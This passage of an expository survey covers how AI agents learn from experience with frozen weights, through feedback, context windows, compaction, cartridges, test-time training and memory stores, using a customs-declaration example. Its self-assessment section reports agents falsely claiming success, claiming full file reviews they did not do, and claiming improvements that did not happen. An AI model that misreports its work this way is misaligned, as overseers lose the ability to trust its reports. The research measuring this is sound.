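*Learning on the Job* tested how much a frozen model can learn from two of these signals. Its 97 tasks came from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by another language model. The agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded if its actions left the database in the correct final state. *Learning on the Job* ran the full set of tasks four times in sequence.

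One version of the agent had the documents but no memory. A second was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, much as *Continual Learning Exam* allows a second submission after diagnostic feedback. The second and third versions then wrote a rule like "when this situation arises, do that". After a failure with no correction, the agent could record only what to avoid, because it had no evidence of what would have worked.

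| Share of attempts that succeeded | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction | Reading the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not run | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The gains appeared between rounds, as expected if memory caused them. In the first round, the three versions of Mistral Large solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks. By the fourth, the version with verdicts solved 14 and the version with corrections solved 23. Corrections mattered most on the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory. It solved 22 of them at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts alone. However, the version with verdicts alone repeated its successes more reliably, solving a task again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the version with corrections.

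The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which each model could read the rules the other had built up from corrections but couldn't add to them. Both models did better than they had without memory. Mistral Large, the weaker model, did better with Claude's rules than with its own, because Claude had solved many tasks that Mistral couldn't. An importer that changed models could therefore expect to keep much of what the old agent had learned.

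These results show learning about situations that recur. By the end of the first round, the memory held rules from dozens of other tasks, yet first-round scores were close to those without memory. There is therefore little sign that the rules helped with new problems, which the paper attributes to each task depending on its own rule. A supplier's odd habit is that kind of problem, and it does recur. But feedback in the experiment was always correct and came immediately after each conversation, while the paper acknowledges that real signals arrive "late, missing, or wrong". Each version also ran only once, and the company behind the study makes the memory system it tested.

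### Successes that should not be copied

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from a correct verdict. If the customs office doesn't weigh the container, a declaration with the wrong gross weight will clear, and the agent may conclude that this supplier's packing list is reliable. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call the software equivalent a "lucky pass", where the code passes its tests but the agent used a process that nobody should imitate.

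One study examined 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 programming tasks. For each task, it merged several successful runs into a map of routes known to work. It then scored every other success on how well it matched the map and whether it moved sensibly from exploring the code to changing and testing it. By this measure, 10.7% of the successes were lucky, with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77% of its attempts, but almost a fifth of those successes were lucky.

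About a third of the lucky passes came from agents that tried one thing after another until something worked. Another third were partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps, and these most resemble the unweighed container. The label is imperfect, since 12% of the lucky passes were valid solutions that took an unusual route. The models are also older, so the rates may have changed.

Many training datasets for coding agents keep every run that passed and treat them all as equally good examples. A memory that records a rule after each success has the same weakness. Discarding every failure is wasteful. Sahoo and colleagues found that over half of the failed runs had stayed fairly close to a sequence of steps that worked. Their remedy requires several successful runs at the same task, which a benchmark can supply but an importer usually can't.

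### Where experience should teach, and where it should mislead

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had studied professionals who were confident but wrong. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that cues a person could notice are reliably related to what happens next. The person must also have had a real chance to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players, for example, can learn which bets are good even though any single bet may lose.

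Experience can be worse than useless when feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of a physician who checked his hunches about typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments "wicked". The customs agent could create one for itself by marking one supplier's shipments as doubtful. If the clerk then checks only those shipments, every error the clerk finds will come from that supplier.

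Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but both conditions concern the work and its feedback, so they should apply to agents too. The two researchers cite a review of professions in which livestock judges, test pilots and accountants showed expertise, while stockbrokers, personnel selectors and clinical psychologists did poorly. Agents should therefore learn well from repairing code with good tests or from matching invoices to deliveries, but little from picking shares. They may learn falsehoods from screening job applicants, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

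A single job can include some tasks that are easy to learn from experience and others that are hard. Auditors appeared on both of the review's lists, and one explanation is that they judge concrete figures such as accounts receivable better than signs of fraud. In customs work, weight fields are regular and somebody can check them. Predicting which containers officers will open is harder to learn, because inspections are rare and the selection rules are secret. A run of uninspected shipments would seem to confirm whatever the agent had been doing.

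Agents have two advantages over the people Kahneman and Klein described. A harness can keep the whole log, so an agent can still look up what happened after a delay of three weeks. An agent can also count outcomes across many cases. Kahneman and Klein accept that simple algorithms beat human judges where regularities are weak, mainly because the algorithms apply the same cues the same way every time. An agent that tallied outcomes over thousands of shipments might find a faint pattern, whereas one that wrote a note after each striking case would mostly be storing noise.

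### How well models judge their own work

Most of the evidence suggests that agents can't grade their own work reliably enough to make up for the shortage of outside signals, even though their own judgement is available at every step. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models estimate whether finished solutions to 100 coding tasks were correct, with the same model producing both the solution and the estimate. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Seeing the finished work didn't help. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success beforehand and 82% after reading a plausible patch, which then failed. Kahneman and Klein describe the same weakness in people, whose confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than on how good it is.

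Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, though for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered estimates for good patches as well as bad ones. Stronger agents are not necessarily more likely to report their own failures. *CURA* (2026) tested two agents that operate a computer. The weaker one reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, although 64 of its 331 claims of success were false.

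In a pilot study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Park and Choi found that how well a judge performs depends on what it can observe. An agent repeatedly revised a piece of work whose success depended on simulated users it couldn't observe. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. A separate judge that read the full work and every change did little better. Of the rounds it accepted, 44% had made the result worse. On a task where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge made no false acceptances.

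Available evidence doesn't help an agent that doesn't read it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted easily into their context windows. In 68% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and 80% of the reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had read everything. The log of the agent's tool calls showed which files it had opened. A lesson drawn from the agent's final report rather than from this log would repeat the report's errors.

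Self-assessment may still help decide which work a person should check. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate, but concluded that it was useful for ranking cases. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that the help may be modest. Given one correct and one incorrect patch, their standard reviewers would have rated the correct one higher only 51–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

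## Learning inside the context window

Once an agent has feedback on its work, the fastest way to use it is to leave it in the context window. Nobody has to train the model or decide what the lesson is. The model computes each output from everything in its context, so a correction can change the very next output.

It does this through attention, the operation that lets a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) combine information from different parts of its input. In each layer the model turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are lists of $d$ numbers. To process token $i$, it compares that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point. It then averages the values $v_j$, giving a larger share to tokens whose keys match better:

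$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt d)}$$

When the customs agent reaches the gross weight field for a second shipment from the same supplier, some layers will probably give a large share of their attention to the earlier episode, in which the waybill turned out to be right. That makes the model more likely to output the waybill's figure. The model's weights haven't changed, but it has more keys and values to use.

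Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, improves with fixed weights when its context includes records of its earlier attempts and their outcomes. The model worked through 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing queries for one database or resolving issues in one code repository. They scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any gain had to come from other tasks. Average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, a larger gain than either of two ways of updating the weights achieved alone. The model also looked up less information and finished sooner, but it often skipped inspecting and checking the current task.

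They replayed whole attempts partly because *Continual Learning Bench* had found that raw history can outperform purpose-built memory systems. Their conditions were easier than ordinary work, since the model made sixteen parallel attempts in each round and the replay kept the best one or a successful one, whereas the customs agent files each declaration only once. Experience may also speed up an agent's work more than it improves the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents that kept their state from one task to the next generally found useful solutions earlier than those that started afresh, but the size and duration of the lead varied between models.

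### The memory cost

The software that runs a model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new one. This store, the key-value cache, grows with each token in the context:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 in the formula stands for one key and one value. Heads are attention operations that run side by side within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. For a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the formula gives 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take about 330 GB, which would fill the memory of four H100s (a widely used AI chip with 80 GB) before counting the model's own weights. A token stored as text takes about four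 bytes. An importer can therefore store every log for very little money, but keeping them all where the model can attend to them at once is expensive.

The cache also limits how many users one chip can serve. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) found in *Cartridges* that the peak throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single H100 fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

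A working agent fills a window quickly. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 122,800 tokens per task for office work with files and tools. If each customs declaration took that many, a million-token window would hold eight of them. An agent handling twenty declarations a day would use about 2.5 million tokens daily and about 300 million over six months of working days, which would require a cache of roughly 100 TB. The coding tasks in the same collection were much shorter, at 8,800 tokens each. Even at that length, six months of declarations would need 22 million tokens and a cache of about 7 TB. Amodei's view that longer contexts may suffice therefore depends on much cheaper memory, or on keeping only a small part of the record.

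Newer designs reduce the terms in the formula. The eight key-value heads in the example already reflect the saving from grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Multi-head latent attention stores keys and values in compressed form. Storing each number in one byte rather than two cuts the total in half. Hybrid models use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, in most of their layers. If five out of every six layers in the example kept only the last 8,000 tokens, a million tokens would need about 57 GB instead of 330 GB. Recurrent designs such as Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet replace the cache in some layers with a fixed-size state.

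The designs with the largest savings are worse at exact recall. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models of several designs and tested whether they could find a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. The model with full attention found it 99% of the time, a five-to-one hybrid 21%, and the sliding-window and recurrent models 7%. The windows in these last models covered 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the text, so 7% is about what we would expect if they found only the keys still inside the window. Larger commercial hybrids may do better, but a fixed-size state has to drop some information before the model receives the question.

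### What gets worse as the context grows

Agents tend to work less well in long sessions, even when the whole history fits in the context window. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects that could take thousands of steps across simulated web applications. The strongest model completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no agent completed an entire project. Agents did substantially better when given some of the same subtasks separately, under the same scoring. Context length is only one possible cause, because later subtasks depended on earlier ones and early mistakes could cause later failures.

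*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, offers a more specific explanation. Late in a session, agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request than at the start. They relied on earlier results and did less exploring and checking, which makes an early error harder to find. Resetting the working environment once in mid-session helped agents that were doing badly and hurt those that were doing well. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because the researchers used the same scores to group the tasks and as the baseline for measuring the reset's effect. Still, starting again plausibly helps an agent that has misread a dataset, while one that has understood it loses useful work.

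Agents may almost stop working over longer periods. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran coding agents for tens of hours with few instructions. After a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idling loops, even though the harness was compacting their history. Restarting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read.

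Other material in the context can also interfere with old abilities. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* kept the models' weights fixed and carried no experience forward, but gave agents more tools, skills and specialist agents in stages. Some agents then failed tasks they had solved with a smaller set. In the worst case, backward transfer was −34.7%. An importer that connects its agent to all its systems might therefore make the agent worse at customs declarations.

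### What compaction loses

Most harnesses compact the context window when it fills up. To measure how much this hurts performance, Chen and colleagues collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, a half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models shorten the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the successful run had used. It finished the task 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The step limit probably exaggerates the loss, because an agent that had to repeat some work might have finished with more steps.

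The harm from compaction depended less on the length of the history than on where the agent had stored its progress. In web searches, the evidence was mostly in the context, and success fell from 52.9% when compaction came early to 34.6% when it came late. In coding, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because more of the work was already in the code by the time of a late compaction. Coding agents that resumed from the saved code three quarters of the way through, without a summary, still succeeded 71.9% of the time. The customs agent would be in a similar position to the coding agents if it saved a half-finished declaration in the filing system.

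The failures took two main forms. When a summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent was more likely to stop too early.

An agent often loses the reason for a decision while keeping a record of the decision itself, as when Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation. The summary "gross weight 540 kg entered" records what the customs agent did, but leaves out the product sheet and the arithmetic. If the agent then notices 500 kg on the packing list, it may wrongly change the entry to match. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) tested a related loss on 40 computer-use tasks by showing agents their completed work but hiding the goals, constraints and unresolved requirements. Complete successes fell from 22.5% to 17.5%, a difference of only two tasks, but partial credit fell from 55.9% to 44.0%.

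Developers can train models to compact their context better. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model trained only to imitate examples compacted too often and accumulated errors from one window to the next. A model trained only with reinforcement learning almost stopped compacting within 20 training steps. A model trained with imitation and then reinforcement learning scored 23.9 points higher than with imitation alone and 8.8 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

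### Cartridges

An agent can also compress its history into numbers that the model uses directly, instead of a written summary, which has to put everything it keeps into words. Eyuboglu and colleagues do this with a "cartridge", a small key-value cache that replaces the much larger cache of a long text. They initialize the cartridge with the keys and values of the text's opening, for example its first 2,048 tokens, then train only these numbers while keeping the model's weights frozen.

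Their first attempt trained the cache to predict the text itself. It reproduced the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but answered other kinds of question badly. Their solution, which they call self-study, has the model quiz itself. The model reads a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens, follows a general instruction such as asking a question or requesting a summary, and then answers itself. Since it reads one passage at a time, the whole text can be longer than its context window. Training on these conversations then minimises

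$$\sum_{(x,c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(F(\cdot\mid c,x_{<i})\;\|\;F_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the passage, $x$ is the conversation about it, and $Z$ is the cartridge. $F$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token with the passage in context, $F_Z$ gives them with only the cartridge, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. This is distillation with the same model as both teacher and student.

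Across the researchers' benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of having the text in context while using 38.6 times less memory, which allowed 26.4 times the peak output. In one test, a Llama model with a 128,000-token window had to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook. With a cartridge of the whole book, the model did better than with the first 130,000 tokens in context, and as well as with a 60,000-token version shortened by hand. The researchers could also join cartridges trained separately on two companies' annual reports and ask questions that needed both reports.

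The main drawback is training time, which was about half an hour on eight H100s for an 8-billion-parameter model. The importer could process tariff schedules or last year's declarations overnight, but training would be too slow for a correction that the agent needs for the next shipment. Even at the average saving, the 100 TB cache for six months of work would shrink only to about 2.6 TB, so an agent would still have to be selective. The tests also used finished documents, whereas a cartridge of an agent's own logs would presumably preserve its mistakes.

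### Updating part of the network while it reads

Tandon and colleagues dispense with the separate training stage. Their model, TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training), changes some of its own weights as it reads. It uses sliding-window attention over the last 8,000 tokens, so it needs another way to keep older material. After every 1,000 tokens, it measures how badly it predicted them and adjusts its weights to predict them better:

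$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\nabla L_i(W_{i-1})$$

$W_i$ are the changeable weights after the $i$-th block of 1,000 tokens, and $L_i$ is the average prediction error over that block. The gradient $\nabla L_i$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each is paired with a second, fixed feed-forward layer, which protects what the model learned in its original training.

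An ordinary model gains little from such updates because its developers trained it to perform well without them. In TTT-E2E, developers instead run the updates on each training text before release, add up the model's errors along the way and adjust the starting weights $W_0$ to reduce the total. Starting from these weights, the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a text as it reads.

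At 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted book text slightly better than a model with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it processed its input 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the text got longer. But TTT-E2E found the hidden pass-key only 6% of the time at the longest length, no better than a sliding window without updates. It retains what helps predict the text in general and drops details that look irrelevant. A customs agent built this way might pick up a supplier's habits from many packing lists, but it would still need to look up a container number in the file. Training was also 3.4 times slower than with full attention on 8,000-token texts, the length at which most training takes place. The updates restarted from $W_0$ with each new text, so these experiments didn't test keeping them from one job to the next.

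### Training on sequences of tasks

Developers can also keep a model's design unchanged and train it to work with a growing history. Romain Froger and colleagues do this in *No Reset* (2026), which turns two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks where the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as old context and errors accumulated. Voss (2026) describes this work in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* but doesn't give the size of the effects. A good score on single declarations may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent will handle its fiftieth declaration in one session.

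Froger and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to whole sequences of tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on separate tasks doesn't reward a model for leaving things in good order, because the next task starts clean. In a sequence, a careless summary or a misplaced file can reduce the agent's reward several tasks later, so training can discourage it. Voss reports that this made agents more reliable in continuous work, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using long training sequences in which the model alternates between solving tasks and updating its context. Both methods change the weights before deployment, so the importer's agent could run on a fixed model and still be better at carrying a correction from one declaration to the next.

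## How agents record, retrieve and revise lessons

Managing the context window better helps only within a session, and keeping six months of full logs in the window would cost too much. Agents that learn over longer periods therefore usually rely on a memory store, a collection of written lessons or past cases. The harness copies a few items from it into the context when they seem relevant. The model's weights stay the same, so how much the agent improves depends on how well the system writes, retrieves and revises those items.

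Reflexion and ExpeL, both from 2023, became models for later systems that record lessons as free text. A Reflexion agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads the note before trying again. ExpeL draws general lessons from a collection of successful and failed runs and uses them on new tasks. Such lessons are easy to write but hard to maintain. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that as a collection grows, it may contain outdated, repeated or conflicting lessons and becomes hard to check.

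### Writing the lesson down

When the customs agent has worked out the supplier's habit, the harness can save the whole log, or the model can write a short note. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured where each approach loses accuracy, using 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. With notes, 80% of the lost accuracy came from information the model lost while writing them. When the harness kept the original text in chunks and searched it, 81% of the loss came from searches that missed the right chunk. Both models were small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may write better notes.

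A good note about the supplier would therefore include its evidence and limits: "Supplier X enters net weight as gross. Seen once, 3 June: packing list 500 kg, waybill 540 kg, product sheet 1,000 × 0.5 kg. Take gross weight from the waybill. Not checked for other suppliers."

The agent could also record the habit that led to the discovery, comparing the two documents before filling in a weight. Habits seem to transfer to new settings better than facts do. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming work, then had GPT-5 classify how the memories had helped on tasks the agents had failed without them. The useful content was mostly working methods, such as inspecting code before editing it and respecting the required output format. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Another importer's agent could probably use the habit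 of comparing documents, but would have no use for the note on Supplier X.

### Finding it again

To retrieve a lesson, the harness compares the new task with a key stored beside each item, often a description of the task that produced it. Some systems count shared words. Others use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a query $q$ and a key $k$, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

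$$\text{similarity}(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

The harness then copies the items with the highest scores into the context. If the importer changes its embedding model, it has to reconvert every key, because numbers from different models aren't comparable. Goyal and Ray found that converting all the entries to a newer model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while converting only half of them raised it by 5.0. The half-converted system kept running without an error message.

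Two tasks can also sound alike but need different procedures. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. An agent with frozen weights did 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y", followed by 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y". It stored the full log of each attempt, and at the start of each task the harness retrieved the most similar log. The agent then solved 71.0% of new cleaning tasks, compared with 80.5% for an agent that had practised only cleaning. Logs of the plain tasks leave out the washing, and they lowered success most, by 26 points, on tasks that the model couldn't solve without memory.

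Practice on the plain tasks did help when the agent stored about three pieces of general advice per task instead of the log, raising success on the cleaning tasks from 65.5% to 72.0%. Full logs were much better when the store held only the right kind of case, but lost that advantage in a mixed store. The experiment used one model and two runs per condition, so the smaller differences may not replicate. For the customs agent, the log of an earlier shipment is probably the best guide to the next shipment from the same supplier but a risky guide to shipments from other suppliers. The harness could reduce this risk by filtering logs by supplier name before comparing anything else.

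The timing of retrieval also matters. When each piece of advice had its own key, searching every four steps instead of only at the start raised success on the cleaning tasks from 55.0% to 79.5%. *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, likewise argues that the value of a past experience depends on the state of the agent that receives it. In the earlier example, a note about gross weight is most useful at step 22 of 40, when the agent is about to fill in that field.

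### Reusing whole cases

Case-based reasoning, an AI method much older than language models, stores past cases and adapts them. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes its four steps as retrieving a similar case, reusing its solution, revising it to fit, and retaining the result as a new case. The customs agent would retrieve its last declaration for Supplier X, use it as a template, and replace the quantities and weights. It would save the new declaration once it had cleared.

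Ma and colleagues' own system stores less of the original case. It sorts what the agent learned into facts about the domain, rules drawn from failures, reusable procedures and an ordering of cases by difficulty.

Models tend to copy a retrieved case without revising it enough. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "experience following": the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but otherwise the agent repeats the error, and the harness may save the new mistake as another example.

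The largest effect came from an agent that wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records. It ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, and saw four similar past cases with each question. With a fixed store of 100 cases, it answered 16.9% of the questions correctly. Adding every new case, right or wrong, lowered this to 13.0%. Accuracy rose to 31.4% when another language model chose which cases to keep, and to 38.9% when only correct answers were added. A driving agent also did worse when it kept everything, though an agent that classified network attacks was hardly affected. The best filter compared each answer with the true one, as a careful human reviewer might. The importer's clerk checks few declarations that closely, so the agent would often have to choose between a small store of checked cases and a large store of doubtful ones.

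### Editing a playbook item by item

Some systems have the model rewrite its whole memory after every task, which can lower accuracy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose accuracy was 66.7% with a memory of 18,282 tokens. At the next step, the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no memory.

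Their alternative, ACE, stores the memory as a playbook of separate entries. Each has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often the agent has found it helpful or harmful. An update has four steps:

1. A model in the role of Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context, and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. A Reflector studies the attempt and its outcome, and works out what the agent should learn. It may revise its conclusions several times.
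3. A Curator turns them into a few short new entries.
4. Ordinary software adds the entries to the playbook, updates the counters and uses embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates.

The same model can play all three roles. No model rewrites the whole playbook, so an entry on Supplier X would keep its exact wording when the agent learned something about Supplier Y.

ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.5% on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated email, file and other applications. An earlier method that rewrote its memory reached 51.9%. Neither method received the correct answers, but the agents could see whether their code ran. On a financial labelling task that gave no such signal, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% without correct answers and raised it to 76.7% with them. The counters can also mislead when feedback is poor, because they record which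 entries the model rated as helpful. A long playbook takes less computation than its length suggests, because the harness sends the same text each time and the provider can cache the earlier computation. In one test, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache.

### How revision damages good lessons

Even lessons from correct solutions can become harmful if a model keeps revising them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. To solve each one, the model had to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The model received the correct solutions and wrote lessons from them, revising its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the 19 puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved all of them.

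A larger version of the test, with 33 puzzles and ten runs, shows that this wasn't bad luck. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each puzzle in at least one run. After ten rounds of revision, it failed 13 of the 33 in all ten runs.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers gave the model the same examples in the same order but restricted what each update could do:

| What the update could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
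|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting lessons hurt performance, and so did letting the model see its old lessons, presumably because a mistake in one influenced the next. Deleting lessons helped. But even the best way of writing lessons did worse than keeping the original records, which suggests that the model lost some information when it first summarised them.

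The model damaged lessons by merging puzzles that only looked alike and by dropping the conditions under which a lesson applied. When it saw many similar examples in a row, it also learned their surface details and failed on simple variations.

ACE avoids rewriting everything wholesale, but it still replaces records with lessons. On AppWorld and ALFWorld, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that showing the agent all its past logs beat ACE in six of seven comparisons. With GPT-5.4-mini on ALFWorld, for example, the success rate was 54% without memory, 79% with ACE and 90% with the logs. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, which scored 74% with ACE and 66% with the logs.

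These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, who found that general advice carried over to new tasks better than logs did. The difference may be that Hu and colleagues' agent received one log, which could easily be the wrong one, whereas the agents here had the whole memory in context and could ignore what didn't apply. An importer with years of declarations can't show its agent everything, so it needs some summarising, but it would be safer to keep the originals as well.

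Newer models have the same problem. The researchers let four of them manage their own memory in a coding harness, where they could inspect, revise and delete what they had stored. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%, while GLM 5.2 returned to its starting score of 22%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting score, rising from 40% to 58% before falling to 48%.

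### Repairing a rule that became too broad

Suppose the customs agent has found two more suppliers with the same habit. During a nightly revision, it merges its three notes into one: "Suppliers enter net weight as gross. Put the packing list's figure in the net field and take gross weight from the waybill." The new note is shorter and covers all three cases, but it no longer names the suppliers.

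Supplier Z then sends a packing list with only a gross weight, correctly given as 620 kg. The agent follows its rule and enters 620 kg as the net weight. The clerk changes it to 580 kg.

In ACE, this would add one to the rule's "harmful" counter. But the rule may already have a dozen "helpful" marks from the three suppliers it fits, so it would still look reliable. The agent needs to notice that the rule fits only some suppliers. It should then withdraw the broad rule, restore the three narrow ones, and add a general instruction to compare the packing list's figure with the product sheet. It should also recheck every declaration it filed while the broad rule was in force.

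The agent can restore the narrow rules only if it still has the records they came from. Goyal and Ray tried to repair notes that a new model had inherited from an old one. Their target was 90% of the accuracy the new model had with its own notes. Rewriting the notes without the original records failed in all 48 cases. With the records, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one of the two directions they tested.

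In *Holding a Steady Course*, Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026) built KEEL, a system that handles this kind of correction one claim at a time. Each claim in a stored skill has a status and a link to its evidence. A claim with weak evidence begins as a draft, which the working agent can't see. Independent support from another task makes it provisional and visible, and a successful later use makes it confirmed. Direct evidence against a claim makes it contradicted and hides it again. A corrected claim gets a new identifier, and the system retires the old one but keeps it on file. The clerk's correction would mark the rule about all suppliers as contradicted, and the narrower rules would enter as new claims, each with its own evidence.

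The researchers tested KEEL on 166 tasks in 20 families, each made up of related tasks of increasing difficulty. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 44.0% without stored knowledge, 53.6% with the benchmark's own method of writing skills, and 65.7% with KEEL. KEEL did no better than the benchmark's method on the first task of each family, when there was nothing yet to remember, but led from the second task onwards, as we would expect if the gain came from experience. KEEL also raised the average cost of a task from $0.19 to $0.80. It depends on a checker that reports on each requirement separately, and an agent gets much less information from a customs office that simply accepts its declaration.

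A system can also discard items because of what happens when the agent uses them. Xiong and colleagues deleted a stored case $i$ when

$$f_i>n\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}u_m\le\beta$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the harness has retrieved the case, $u_m$ is the agent's score on the $m$-th task that used it, and $n$ and $\beta$ are thresholds. On the hospital questions, deleting cases by this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. When the system also dropped cases the agent seldom used, it kept 248 cases instead of 1,012, and accuracy stayed about the same. The version published in 2026 describes later results as free quality labels for memories, which is true only if somebody checks the later tasks anyway. When a language model did the scoring, deletion made the driving and network agents worse.

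### Forgetting with frozen weights

An agent with frozen weights can still show the functional forgetting described earlier, in which newer notes keep an older one out of the context. Hu and colleagues observed this in BabyAI, a simulation in which an agent moves around a grid of rooms. Their agent, which stored each piece of advice separately, first learned a mixture of tasks, such as picking up objects and opening doors, and then a long run of tasks that all involved finding an object. Its success rate on the original mixture fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, below the 70% it had achieved with no memory.

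The second stage had added many nearly identical pieces of advice about searching a grid, and memory searches now returned these when the older advice would have been more useful. There was no loss when the agent bundled the advice from each task into one entry. Separate entries did better on another measure, with experience on the first kind of task raising success on the second from 32% to 47%, but the model scored 49% on the second kind without memory.

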